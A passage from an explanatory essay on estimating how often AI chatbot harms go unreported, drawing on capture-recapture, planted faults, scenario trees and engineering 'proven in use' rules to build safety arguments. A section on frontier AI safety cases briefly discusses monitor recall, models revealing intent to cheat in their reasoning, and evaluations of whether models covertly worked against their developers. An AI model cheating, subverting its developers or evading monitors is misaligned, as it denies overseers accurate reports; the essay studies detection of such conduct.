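This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. According to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018), people have also used capture–recapture to estimate how many faults remain in a large body of software.

For an AI system, complaints can be the first catch and an audit the second. Suppose users complain about 40 harms, an audit of the same period finds 200, and 8 are in both groups. The estimated total is 40 × 200 / 8 = 1,000, so d is 40 / 1,000, or 4 per cent.

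The audit alone gives the same value of d, 8 divided by 200. The new information is the total, which implies that the audit missed 800 harms. Because the overlap is only 8, chance could greatly affect both estimates, so d could plausibly be from about 2 to 8 per cent, and the total from about 500 to 2,000.

Rey, Gras and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency*, applied the method to kidney injuries caused by medicines at a French university hospital. Their expert review of six months of records found 445 cases. The national database of drug side effects contained 36 cases from the same hospital and period, of which 27 were also among the 445. The estimated total is therefore 445 × 36 / 27, or 593. Staff had reported about 6.1 per cent of these cases, although French law requires health professionals to report side effects. The expert review had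 missed 9 of the 36 reported cases.

Staff reported about 10.5 per cent of the injuries that began before the patient came to hospital but only 3.0 per cent of those that began inside it. The reported cases were also more severe, with 53 per cent in the most severe grade, compared with 18 per cent of the cases that appeared only in the hospital's records.

Capture–recapture requires that both channels use the same definition of harm, cover the same people and period, and let us match entries that describe the same event. It also requires that a harm's chance of appearing in one channel doesn't depend on whether it appears in the other. This last condition is the hardest to meet, because users are more likely to report conspicuous harms and auditors are more likely to notice them.

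In the following example, people complain about one in ten of the conspicuous harms and none of the subtle ones, while auditors find one in five of the conspicuous harms and one in thirty of the subtle ones:

| | Harms | Complaints | Found by audit | Found by both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Conspicuous | 400 | 40 | 80 | 8 |
| Subtle | 3,600 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Total | 4,000 | 40 | 200 | 8 |

The developer sees the same 40, 200 and 8 as before, so it again estimates 1,000 harms and a d of 4 per cent. There are actually 4,000 harms, so d is 1 per cent. If the developer used 4 per cent to interpret a later period without complaints, its upper bound on the harm rate would be a quarter of the correct value. This error would disappear if the auditors were equally good at finding both kinds of harm, even if they found few of either.

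One channel can also directly affect the other. In *Legionnaires’ disease*, a study of reporting in Wallonia, Belgium, the microbiologists who supplied the second list of cases were legally required to report those cases to the first. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The same would happen if a company audited conversations partly because users had complained about them. If auditors instead skipped those conversations to save time, the overlap would be too small and the company would underestimate d.

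*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that used such databases, explains that checking whether two lists are independent of each other requires at least one more source, and it strongly recommends using three or more. A developer that has complaints and an audit might add a user survey as a third source. But the survey won't help much if its respondents overlook the same subtle harms.

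Some formulas are less sensitive to the problem. *Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* uses one called Chao's lower bound, which works from the number of cases that appear once and the number that appear twice. In the example above, 224 harms appear once and 8 appear twice, so the estimate is

232 + 224² / (4 × 8) = 1,800

The estimate of 1,800 is closer than 1,000 to the true total of 4,000 harms, but it is still less than half that number. If the two channels were independent, 1,000 would be correct and 1,800 would be much too high.

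Capture–recapture is hard to apply to public databases of AI incidents. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, held 9,218. The two define incidents slightly differently, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out that incident databases rely on media coverage. If both include an incident because their editors read the same news story, they haven't found it independently, and the overlap reflects media coverage.

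*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which describes a collection of aviation accident records, reports a plan that failed for a similar reason. The researchers planned to make an estimate by comparing their collection with two worldwide lists of accidents. They abandoned it because they had already copied both lists into the collection, and no statistical adjustment can make a list independent of a collection that contains it. For AI, *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting audit data directly from the organisations that use the systems instead of relying only on public databases.

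### Planting harmless faults

A developer can create some faults itself, so that it knows where they all are and doesn't rely on an auditor to find them. It might have the medicines chatbot give the wrong release year for a film in 200 randomly chosen conversations, wait a month, count the complaints and then send everyone a correction.

If 12 of the 200 people complain, the estimate of d is 6 per cent, but the true value could be lower. If d were 3.5 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of receiving 12 or more complaints, so 3.5 per cent is the 95 per cent lower confidence limit. This limit is the safer value to use when estimating how large the harm rate could be. After a million conversations without a complaint about some harm, the upper bound on that harm's rate is 50 per million if d is 6 per cent and 86 per million if d is 3.5 per cent.

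A bound of 86 per million is still a little too low. The limit on d and the bound on the harm rate each have a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10 per cent. Using 97.5 per cent limits for both reduces that maximum to 5 per cent and raises the bound to about 120 per million.

These calculations also assume that people would report a real harm as often as they report the wrong year for a film. They might report it more often, because they care more about their health than about films. The French hospital's staff were more likely to report severe injuries, and a study described below found that New York residents report dangerous trees more than three times as fast as illegal damage to trees. If serious harms are easier to notice or more worth reporting, the value of d estimated from the planted faults is too low, which makes the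 developer's bound too cautious.

But a serious harm may be much harder to notice. Anyone who knows the film can spot the wrong year, while few people can tell that two medicines are dangerous together. The planted fault also appears next to the complaint button, so it is easier to trace to the chatbot than an illness that begins weeks later. If serious harms are harder to notice or trace, the planted faults give too high a value of d, and the bound on serious harm is too low.

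The developer can't fix this by planting more realistic faults, because deliberately giving people dangerous medical advice would be indefensible. It could instead pay volunteers to use the chatbot in a simulated setting and tell them afterwards which answers were wrong. This would be safer, but volunteers who know they are in a study may be more attentive than usual, as participants in the laboratory experiments may have been.

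Planted faults are best for estimating how often people report errors they can see, and for comparing complaint channels. If reports of the same planted fault fall from 12 in 200 to 3 in 200 after the developer moves the report button into a menu, that is good evidence that the move made people less likely to report.

### Repeat reports of the same fault

The number of complaints about each problem can sometimes help estimate how many problems went unreported. If ten people call the city about a fallen tree blocking a street, a fallen tree on a similar street would probably get at least one call. If most reported trees get only one call, there are probably many that nobody has reported.

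Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used this idea to measure reporting without a separate count of problems. They analyzed 223,416 requests about street trees that New Yorkers made to the city's parks department between 2017 and 2020. The department's inspectors had noted which requests were about the same incident.

The method treats reports about an incident as arriving at random, at an average rate of λ per day. The first report shows that the incident exists. The researchers leave it out of the count, because they would never have known about the incident without it, and count only the later reports until the city inspects the tree or a fixed period ends. The estimate of λ is then

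λ = number of repeat reports / total number of days watched

The average time between an incident and its first report is 1/λ days. Liu and colleagues prove that without repeat reports, nobody could separate how often incidents happen from how often people report them, which is the same problem as separating h from d.

Suppose that users of a chatbot's website report 50 different faults, such as a button that does nothing. The developer watches each fault for 10 days after the first report and receives 100 repeat reports in total. The reporting rate, λ, is 100/500, or 0.2 per day, so the average wait for a first report is five days. If a fault normally lasts 10 days before a routine update removes it, the chance that nobody reports it is e^(−0.2 × 10), or about 14 per cent. The detection probability is therefore about 86 per cent. This is the chance that at least one person reports the fault,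 and it can be high even if each affected person is very unlikely to complain.

In New York, the estimated wait for a first report about a high-risk hazard was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a typical problem with roots, sewers or pavements, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Inspectors said these problems are often underground, where residents can't see them. Neighbourhoods with more graduates, higher incomes and more white residents tended to report faster, so a city that relied on reports would respond more slowly to the same problem in other neighbourhoods.

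The researchers tested their estimates using Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit the city on 4 August 2020. The parks department received more than 15,000 requests that day, compared with about 200 on a usual day. Since the researchers knew roughly when the damage had happened, they could measure how long people took to report it. When they sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' average predicted and actual delays were strongly correlated, at 0.88. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The method therefore seems good at comparing kinds of incident or neighbourhoods, but poor at predicting when someone will report a particular incident.

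The method only works when many people can see the same problem and report it independently. It suits faults that affect every user, such as the update that made ChatGPT flatter people, and Liu and colleagues suggest using it for software bugs. They warn that it doesn't easily handle private incidents, such as food poisoning. Most harm from chatbots is private. If a chatbot gives one woman the wrong dose, nobody else can see the conversation, so we can't use her complaint to estimate how many similar mistakes went unreported.

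Even public incidents may attract only one report. The researchers allowed for this in their main model and estimated that about two thirds of incidents would never have drawn a second report, perhaps because an official had marked the tree as already reported. Incidents that nobody reports don't enter the data. If they are less visible than reported incidents in the same category, the estimated reporting rate will be too high.

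### Scenario trees

Governments face a problem like the developer's when they want to show that their farm animals are free of a disease. If no farmer has reported a case, the disease may be absent or present but unnoticed. Martin, Cameron and Greiner (2007) introduced a method for supporting claims that a disease is absent in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* calls it the current reference method for such claims.

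The analyst draws a *scenario tree*, a diagram of the steps required to get from an infection to a confirmed case, with a probability for each step. Branches divide the animals into groups with different risks of infection or different chances of detection. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path, then adds the results for the paths that end in detection.

Hadorn, Seric Haracic and Stärk (2008), in *Comparative assessment of passive surveillance in disease-free and endemic situation*, did this for *Brucella melitensis*, a bacterium that makes sheep and goats miscarry and can also infect people. Switzerland had not had a case since 1985. The researchers estimated that a Swiss farmer whose animals miscarried would call a vet 20 per cent of the time, that the vet would take a sample 50 per cent of the time, and that the test would detect the infection 95 per cent of the time.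 In a large infected flock, the probability of detection is therefore

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.095

The model put the chance of a report at zero for flocks of fewer than 20 animals, because the researchers assumed that such a flock would have only one infected animal and that a farmer would not call the vet about a single miscarriage. These small flocks made up 80.8 per cent of Swiss flocks, so a national average would have hidden that farmers' reports gave no information about most flocks.

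According to the tree, if 0.2 per cent of Swiss flocks were infected, the system had a 29 per cent chance of finding at least one of them in a year. Someone who started with even odds that the disease was present at that level should, after a year without a case, be only about 58 per cent confident that it wasn't. For Bosnia and Herzegovina, where the disease was common and farmers knew about it, the researchers estimated that the same system would have had a 76 per cent chance of finding the disease if 0.2 per cent of flocks were infected.

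People therefore become worse at detecting a problem when they seldom see it. The same paper mentions bluetongue, another animal disease. Swiss farmers and vets reported three suspected cases in the first five months of 2007, 24 in the four months after an information campaign in June, and 61 in November alone, after the first case was confirmed in October. Some of the increase may reflect the spread of the disease, but reports had already risen after the campaign, before anyone had confirmed a case.

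The formula d = p_n × p_a × p_r is a scenario tree with a single path. A developer could add branches for different users and different harms, such as sudden illness and slow kidney damage. They could also add steps for what happens to a complaint after someone sends it. The expanded tree would show which step loses the most cases. Based on the Swiss tree, Hadorn and colleagues suggested information campaigns for farmers with large flocks and blood tests for small flocks, where better reporting would not help.

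The weakness of a tree is its inputs. The 20 and 50 per cent figures came from Hadorn's own experience, and Swiss farmers were legally required to report every miscarriage, so another expert might have chosen quite different numbers. Halving both probabilities would reduce detection in large flocks from 9.5 to about 2.4 per cent. The researchers used ranges instead of single values to allow for some of this uncertainty, but a range from the same expert can be wrong too. The inputs are still guesses rather than measurements, but a tree lets readers see them and dispute them one at a time.

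### Comparing groups

A developer that can't estimate d may still be able to use complaints to find out whether one group suffers more harm than another. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions this requires.

Their main quantity is the *report-to-incidence ratio*, the probability that a person files a report divided by the probability that the person suffers the harm. If 2 per cent of loan applicants complain of unfair treatment and 10 per cent suffer it, the ratio is 0.2. The ratio differs slightly from d, the share of harms that would be reported, because it also counts reports from people who suffered no harm.

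Suppose that a group makes up 20 per cent of applicants but files 35 per cent of the reports. It appears among the reports 1.75 times as often as its size would suggest. Part of the excess could arise because members of the group complain more readily. If we assume that the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most 1.25 times the average, willingness to complain can't explain all of it. The group's risk of harm must be at least

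1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4

times the average. In general, if the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of the population, and its ratio is at most b times the average, its relative risk is at least β/b.

Dai and colleagues used reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination to test how soon this approach would have identified young men as the group most at risk. With β set to 2, their three statistical tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, which would have been in February or March 2021. They already knew which illness to look for, so a real monitoring system might have taken longer.

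The conclusion depends entirely on b. In the earlier example of the medicines chatbot, half of the users had medical training and filed almost all of the complaints, although both groups suffered equal harm. β is then about 2. Someone who assumed that b was 1.25 would conclude that trained users had at least 1.6 times the average risk, but b is also about 2, so the relative risk is 1. The same mistake would make untrained users look safer because they are less able to notice harm.

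The paper also gives a formula for a group's actual rate of harm, but using it requires knowing the rates at which people file true and false reports. For example, suppose a group files 1.5 times as many reports per person as the population does. If its harmed members report at twice the population's average rate and its unharmed members report at the average rate, half of the group has been harmed. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that these reporting rates are "not directly estimable from reporting data". A developer would have to get them from one of the other methods, such as an audit of each group, or assume them.

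When there are no complaints at all, comparing groups is no help, because no group has a larger share of zero.

### Harms that nobody recognises

All of these methods require somebody to recognise the harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. People and monitors evidently catch different things, which is a reason to use both. But the paper warns that developers may be unable to detect some harms that are spread thinly over many people, and that finding these depends entirely on reports from those affected.

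Sometimes those people can't recognise the harm either, as the experiments with slanted writing assistants suggest. Capture–recapture can't count these cases, because they appear in neither channel. If we add 10,000 of them to the 4,000 harms in the earlier table, the complaints, audit findings and overlap stay at 40, 200 and 8, so the estimated total is still 1,000.

When neither users nor auditors can recognise a harm, planted faults don't help estimate how often it would be reported, since a fault must be recognisable for anyone to report it. There are also no repeat reports to count. An analyst can include such a harm in a scenario tree, but only by guessing the probability that someone notices it, which may be zero. An experiment or a comparison of large groups can sometimes reveal the harm, but only after somebody suspects it and knows what to measure. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*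 warns readers not to treat anything in it as "an estimate of events that no authority recorded". A developer that publishes a value of d should likewise warn that it doesn't cover harms that neither its users nor its auditors could recognise.

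## Stating detection assumptions in a safety argument

A developer that cites a lack of complaints as evidence of safety should state in the same document what it assumes about detection. Engineers have argued over such claims for decades. Between 2008 and 2010, Andy Loebl worked for the US nuclear regulator on a proposal to run an American company's software in new power reactors. The company argued that the software was suitable because it had operated for four or five decades without a failure. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) recalls that he had to find grounds for accepting or rejecting this argument.

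### Equipment that is "proven in use"

Engineers call a component *proven in use* when its service record is good enough to justify using it in a new safety system. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, allows this under strict conditions. The 61508 Association's *Technical Guide Proven in Use* (2023) lists the minimum evidence the user needs: a formal system for gathering reliability data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones, a record of the hours in use, and evidence that the old and new applications are clearly comparable. These three requirements correspond to the awareness, breadth and similarity that the court required in *Forrest v. Beloit*.

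*Can an E/E/PE safety related system contain hardware and/or software*, a page from the automation equipment maker Omron, adds that users may rely only on functions whose record meets the requirements. By the same rule, a chatbot's years of summarising medical leaflets would not count as experience of advising people which medicines to combine.

Both lists cover awareness, but neither includes a figure for the detection probability, d, which is the share of dangerous failures that the recording system would catch. An assessor decides whether data collection is adequate, so d remains implicit.

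The statistics that engineers apply to these records require a value for d, which is usually set to 1. Ladkin (2015) told an email list for safety engineers that any such calculation assumes that future inputs will have the same distribution as past ones, and that every software failure is certain to be noticed and recorded. He called the second assumption "perfect failure detection". In another exchange, Drew Rae told Peter Bishop that engineers may calculate a limit from a period with no failures, but they still need a reliable way to count failures.

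IEC 61508 has an annex on evaluating software from operational experience. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, called the annex sparse and sometimes misleading, and began a project to replace it.

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, has its own proven-in-use rules. For components whose failure could be most dangerous, they require about 1.2 billion hours of service without an "observable incident", enough to support, with 70 per cent confidence, a rate below one per billion hours. An observable incident is a failure that the component caused, that could have endangered people, and that somebody reported to the manufacturer. Counting an incident therefore depends on someone attributing it to the component and reporting it, but the calculation has no term for unreported incidents. Car makers must monitor their products in the field,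 which helps, but they can meet the target number of hours without estimating d.

### Monitoring duties after release

UL 4600, an American standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products, connects monitoring to the safety case through *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with thresholds, each attached to a particular claim. For example, a developer might claim that its car rarely passes cyclists too closely, and measure close passes per thousand kilometres. If the rate exceeds the threshold, the developer has to find out what is wrong with the claim or the argument for it, even if no cyclist has complained.

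Counting close passes with the car's sensors is a large improvement on waiting for complaints, but the sensors may miss some, so the count has its own detection probability. A developer can leave that probability unstated. It could also use d, the probability that users report a fault, as an indicator. For example, it could plant harmless faults every quarter and review its safety case if users report too few of them.

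Article 72 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Once the Act's rules for these systems apply, providers will have to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout each system's lifetime. A provider that only waited for complaints would struggle to show that it was doing this. But the article neither sets a detection probability nor requires providers to estimate one. It also exempts sensitive operational data held by police forces, so a company that sells facial recognition to the police could still know little about what happens to the people the police search for.

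Article 73 requires providers to report a serious incident to the authorities once they have established a causal link between their system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Somebody must therefore notice the harm and connect it to the system before the provider has to report it.

A Chinese regulation of August 2023 requires companies that offer generative AI to create channels for users to report problems, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). These channels can raise p_r but not p_n.

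Wei and Heim also cite an estimate that about 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports come from one central system, but at least ten others contribute. They use the example to argue for collecting reports from many kinds of people, since those who know about an AI incident may be scattered along the supply chain. They also warn that people may not volunteer reports to an agency that could fine them, so a regulator that imposes penalties based on voluntary reports may lower d.

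### Safety cases for frontier AI

Safety cases for frontier models, the most advanced AI models, are recent. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan still described the debate as nascent.

On 28 September 2026, after that summer's incidents with runaway agents, OpenAI published guidelines for training models with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because rigorous arguments are harder to make about AI models than about aircraft or nuclear plants.

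OpenAI's guidelines include live monitoring with high *recall*, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Recall is the monitor's detection probability, the share of real misbehaviour that it flags. The word "high" does not specify a value. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the journalist 卜 describes the requirement as catching known types of misbehaviour. A developer can measure recall on known types by planting examples, but the result may not hold for types nobody has thought of.

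The paper also describes a "dissent report", in which another member of the team looks for flaws in the safety case and the people running the training must respond. The dissenter would be well placed to ask how a monitor that raised no alarms could have missed something.

According to The Indian Express, the guidelines do not cover the use of finished models inside or outside the company, so they have no bearing on whether a ChatGPT user would complain. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi calls the full list a good one to aspire to but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would most like OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when something prevents it or the model abandons it. The company could learn more from records of these near misses than from records of completed harm.

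A later post, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), does extend to deployment. It says that effective monitoring depends on *monitorability*, which is how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that states its intention to cheat in its reasoning is more monitorable than one that omits it. OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. This comes close to stating d openly, but for automatic monitors rather than members of the public.

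Apollo Research is one of four outside organisations that agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI's models. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it plans to assess four claims, including that the models have not attempted subversion (covertly working against their developers) during internal use, and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. An absence of known attempts is weak evidence that none occurred unless that reasoning would be detectable. Listing the two claims separately lets Apollo test the detection claim on its own.

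### A worked argument about one harm

A developer can treat complaints in the same way. Suppose the chatbot that advises people on combining medicines has become very popular. The developer wants to claim that at most 1 in 100,000 conversations about combining medicines leads to a particular harm, in which the chatbot wrongly approves a combination and the user takes it and becomes ill within a week. In over a year of using the same model, the developer has recorded no complaints about this harm from 75 million relevant conversations, 60 million of them at least three months old.

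To use this record, the developer needs a value for d. Measuring d on the present version is hardly practical, because if the chatbot really is this safe, finding even 100 harmed users would mean following up at least ten million conversations. The developer therefore has to take the value from somewhere else.

Suppose an earlier version of the chatbot had a fault that led it to approve one dangerous combination of tablets. The developer discovered the fault six months later, traced the conversations and had pharmacists interview the users. They identified 2,000 people who had become ill after taking both tablets. Before the pharmacists contacted them, 400 had realised the medicines were to blame, 200 had traced the mistake to the chatbot, and 20 had complained. The developer's records included only 16 of the complaints, because support staff had filed the other four as account questions.

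The table below splits p_r into reporting and recording, because different problems can cause each to fail.

| Part of the argument | Statement | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The harm occurs in at most 1 in 100,000 conversations | No recorded complaint, together with the rows below | One confirmed complaint, which would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 100,000 |
| Exposure | 60 million relevant conversations | Usage logs, with a sample checked by hand | Many of the conversations turn out to be automated tests or about something else |
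| Noticing | 20% of people harmed realise that the medicines made them ill | 400 of 2,000 in the earlier incident | Other combinations cause vaguer symptoms |
| Attribution | 50% of those trace the mistake to the chatbot | 200 of 400 | Users now reach the chatbot through a pharmacy's app, under another name |
| Reporting | 10% of those complain | 20 of 200 | The complaint button has moved |
| Recording | The developer correctly records 80% of complaints | 16 of 20, and monthly test complaints since | Staff misfile more complaints, or dismiss real ones as unfounded |
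| Delay | Complaints arrive within three months | All 16 arrived within ten weeks | Doctors take longer to diagnose other combinations |

Multiplying the four rates gives 0.008, which is also 16 divided by 2,000. Because 16 is a small number, the 95 per cent lower limit on d is only about 0.005, and the developer should use that value.

The developer should calculate this limit from the result for the whole chain, 16 out of 2,000. Multiplying separate 95 per cent lower limits for the four rates would give about 0.0034, which is needlessly pessimistic. The separate rows still show what the developer needs to watch.

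We can check the argument for similarity, breadth and awareness. The 60 million conversations all involve the current model, but the estimate of d comes from an older model and a single pair of tablets. The developer has to explain why other dangerous combinations would be at least as easy to notice. A pharmacist could identify any whose symptoms are vague or slow to appear, and the developer could exclude those from the claim. The true d is lower than the estimate if the people the pharmacists could not reach were less likely to have complained.

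Breadth can also be misleading when most of the use is of one kind. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*, describes a temperature sensor that must keep working in more extreme conditions when the system around it malfunctions. Years of ordinary service would be little evidence of how it performs in that emergency. Similarly, if only 1 per cent of the chatbot's conversations involve a certain heart medicine, the exposure for that medicine is 600,000 conversations. With d at 0.005, the bound on the harm rate in those conversations is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times weaker than the overall claim.

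Awareness depends on the last five rows. Strong evidence for one of them can't make up for having none for another.

### How many conversations the claim needs

The upper bound on the harm rate after N complaint-free conversations is 3/(Nd), so a claim that h is at most 1 in 100,000, at 95 per cent confidence, needs

N = 3 / (0.00001 × d)

With d = 0.005, this requires 60 million conversations, and the developer has just enough. If d were 0.05, 6 million would be enough, and if people reported this harm as reliably as aircraft collisions with wildlife are reported to the regulator, about 330,000 would be enough. A smaller chatbot with a million relevant conversations a year would need 60 years at d = 0.005. Developers are unlikely to keep the same model that long, so for most products an absence of complaints can't support a claim this strong unless d is much higher.

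The claim is also consistent with a good deal of harm, since at a rate of 1 in 100,000 the 60 million conversations would have made 600 people ill. The developer still has to argue separately that this much illness is acceptable, perhaps by comparing it with the harm people suffer when they have nobody to ask.

In calculating the 95 per cent figure, the developer also treated 0.005 as the true value of d, but it is only a 95 per cent lower limit. As with the planted faults, the two 5 per cent chances of error can add up, so the developer can guarantee only 90 per cent joint confidence.

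To guarantee 95 per cent confidence overall, the developer can set each of the two limits at 97.5 per cent. The lower limit on d falls to about 0.0046, and the 3 in the formula rises to about 3.7. Supporting the claim then takes about 81 million conversations. The developer could wait for more conversations, or weaken the claim to about 1.35 in 100,000, which 60 million conversations would support.

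Neither percentage covers the possibility that an assumption is simply false. Bishop suggests a worst-case calculation for this, in which the system always fails if the assumptions are wrong. If there is a 1 per cent chance that they are, the expected harm rate could be as high as

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01

or 1 in 100, a thousand times the claimed limit. A chatbot that made everyone ill would be easy to spot, so this is too pessimistic here. Suppose that the developer also has pharmacists check random answers, and that their checks rule out a harm rate above 1 in 1,000 however rarely users complain. We can then replace the 1 in the formula with 0.001, and the worst case becomes about 1 in 50,000, only twice the claimed limit. Even a fairly rough independent check can therefore do a lot to protect the argument against a mistaken assumption about complaints.

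More use doesn't necessarily strengthen a safety argument. In a discussion of "proven in use" software, one engineer asked why a thousand hours in one environment should count for more than a single hour (*Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*). Software does not wear out, and a program with a fault will fail whenever it meets the input that triggers it. The objection goes too far if each hour brings new inputs, as new conversations usually do. But if a million users ask about the same two painkillers, the developer learns much less than it would from a million different questions.

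### Revising the argument when nobody has complained

Loebl's colleagues on the same email list discussed how to keep a proven-in-use argument up to date. One proposal, in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, would require the supplier to tell an independent assessor about every failure, every change to the software, and any difference between the actual operating environment and the one forecast in the safety case. The assessor would decide whether the case was still valid. If it wasn't, the supplier would have to show by other means that the system was safe, or withdraw it.

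Two of these three triggers can occur without a failure, and so without a complaint. But the proposal would catch a fall in d only if the safety case had forecast how users would behave. If a developer never wrote down its assumption that one in five harmed people would notice, nobody will check whether it is still true.

Users' growing trust in the chatbot is one reason to revise the argument. Suppose that half of users once checked its advice with a pharmacist, who caught any mistake, and that only a tenth do so now. The chatbot makes no more mistakes than before, but nine in ten wrong approvals now reach someone who acts on them, instead of five in ten. The harm rate rises by 80 per cent, so a system that was at the limit of 1 in 100,000 is now at 1.8 in 100,000. The old complaint-free conversations are evidence about the earlier, lower rate.

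Errors can also become harder to spot. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators rejected 59 per cent of wrong answers before the model was trained on human approval and 35 per cent afterwards. If an update reduced p_n for the medicines chatbot in the same proportion, d would fall from 0.005 to about 0.003, and supporting the claim would take about 101 million conversations instead of 60 million.

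Replacing the model weakens the argument more. Unless the developer can show that the new model makes similar mistakes at a similar rate, the 60 million conversations are evidence only about the old model, and N restarts at zero. The developer might justify counting some of those conversations by running both models on the same stored questions and having pharmacists compare the answers. That comparison would then be part of the evidence, with its own assumptions.

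A change of users affects both h and d. If the chatbot launches in a country where older people take more medicines and the complaint form is only in English, harm becomes more common and reports become rarer. The developer can keep its claim for existing users while it collects evidence about the new ones, but it should not add the new users' conversations to N as if h and d were unchanged.

Lastly, an audit may show that d was always lower than the developer believed. If the audit puts the lower limit of d at 0.002, the same 60 million conversations without a complaint show only that the harm rate is at most 1 in 40,000. The developer can no longer claim a limit of 1 in 100,000, even though neither the chatbot nor the number of complaints has changed.

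Under OpenAI's guidelines, the company should similarly be ready to pause all affected training runs as soon as it discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security weakness. A chatbot developer could decide in advance what it will do if d falls below the value it assumed, for example by adding a warning to answers about medicines until it has done a new audit. Deciding beforehand makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient audit.

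### False precision, cost and privacy

A value such as d = 0.005 can look more precise than it is, since two reviewers could estimate d for the same chatbot and disagree by a factor of ten. The developer can instead publish a range and show how the conclusion changes across it. If d could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.02, the claim needs between 15 million and 150 million conversations. A developer with 200 million has enough for any d in that range, but one with 60 million should admit that its claim fails for the lowest values of d.

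Leaving out the number usually amounts to assuming that d is close to 1, which is far less plausible than 0.005 for most harms chatbots cause. But stating a number can also discourage people from thinking further. In his exchange with Bishop, Rae warned that statistical models of reliability may be internally valid but can't confirm their own predictions. A safety argument should therefore include where d came from and what would show that it was wrong, as in the table, and readers should give little weight to a value that lacks both.

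Having pharmacists interview 2,000 people would take months and cost more than a small company could afford. But developers can scale the work to the claim. A company needs no estimate of d if it makes only a modest claim or makes no claim that depends on complaints. Some steps, such as a monthly test complaint, are cheap. Raising d can also save more than it costs, because the developer would need less exposure to support its claim and could do so years earlier.

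Who funds the monitoring also matters. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives, and that independent researchers need money and access. A developer that measures its own d has an interest in a high figure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which outsiders can check companies' safety claims. An outside auditor might begin by asking for the 2,000 cases behind the 0.005 figure.

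Privacy is a harder problem. People tell chatbots about their illnesses because they expect the conversation to stay private, and someone who has asked about abortion pills or antidepressants may be alarmed if a pharmacist calls. Stein and colleagues suggest asking people to donate their data, or using techniques that analyse conversations without revealing who wrote them. Both can work for some of the steps. For example, software can count how many conversations mention an illness without showing the text to anyone, but it can't detect whether a silent user became ill at home.

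Asking for consent may also distort the estimate. Suppose that 30 per cent of users agree to follow-up and that their d is 0.02, while the d for everyone else is 0.002, because people who agree to help are also more likely to complain. If harm is equally common in both groups, the overall d is

0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.002 = 0.0074

A developer that assumed d = 0.02 for everyone would think it needed 15 million conversations when it needed about 41 million. It can reduce this error by recording how many people refuse and assuming a lower d for them. If it can't justify any value of d for them, it should limit its claim to the people who agreed. It should still respect the refusals, because wanting a stronger safety claim doesn't give it a right to override people's medical privacy.

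### When to leave silence out

Sometimes a developer should not use a lack of complaints as evidence at all. One test is to ask how likely the silence would be if the claim were badly wrong. Suppose the medicines chatbot harmed people in 1 in 10,000 conversations, ten times the claimed limit. With 60 million conversations and d at 0.005, we would expect 30 recorded complaints, and the chance of receiving none would be about 1 in 10 trillion. The silence is therefore strong evidence against a rate that high, provided the assumptions hold.

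If a combination damages the kidneys over ten years, perhaps one harmed person in a million would ever trace the damage to the chatbot and complain. At the same harm rate of 1 in 10,000, we would expect 0.006 complaints from 60 million conversations, so the chance of receiving none is 99.4 per cent. A developer that mentioned the lack of complaints as supporting evidence would be telling the truth, but many readers would give it more weight than it deserves, so it is better to leave it out.

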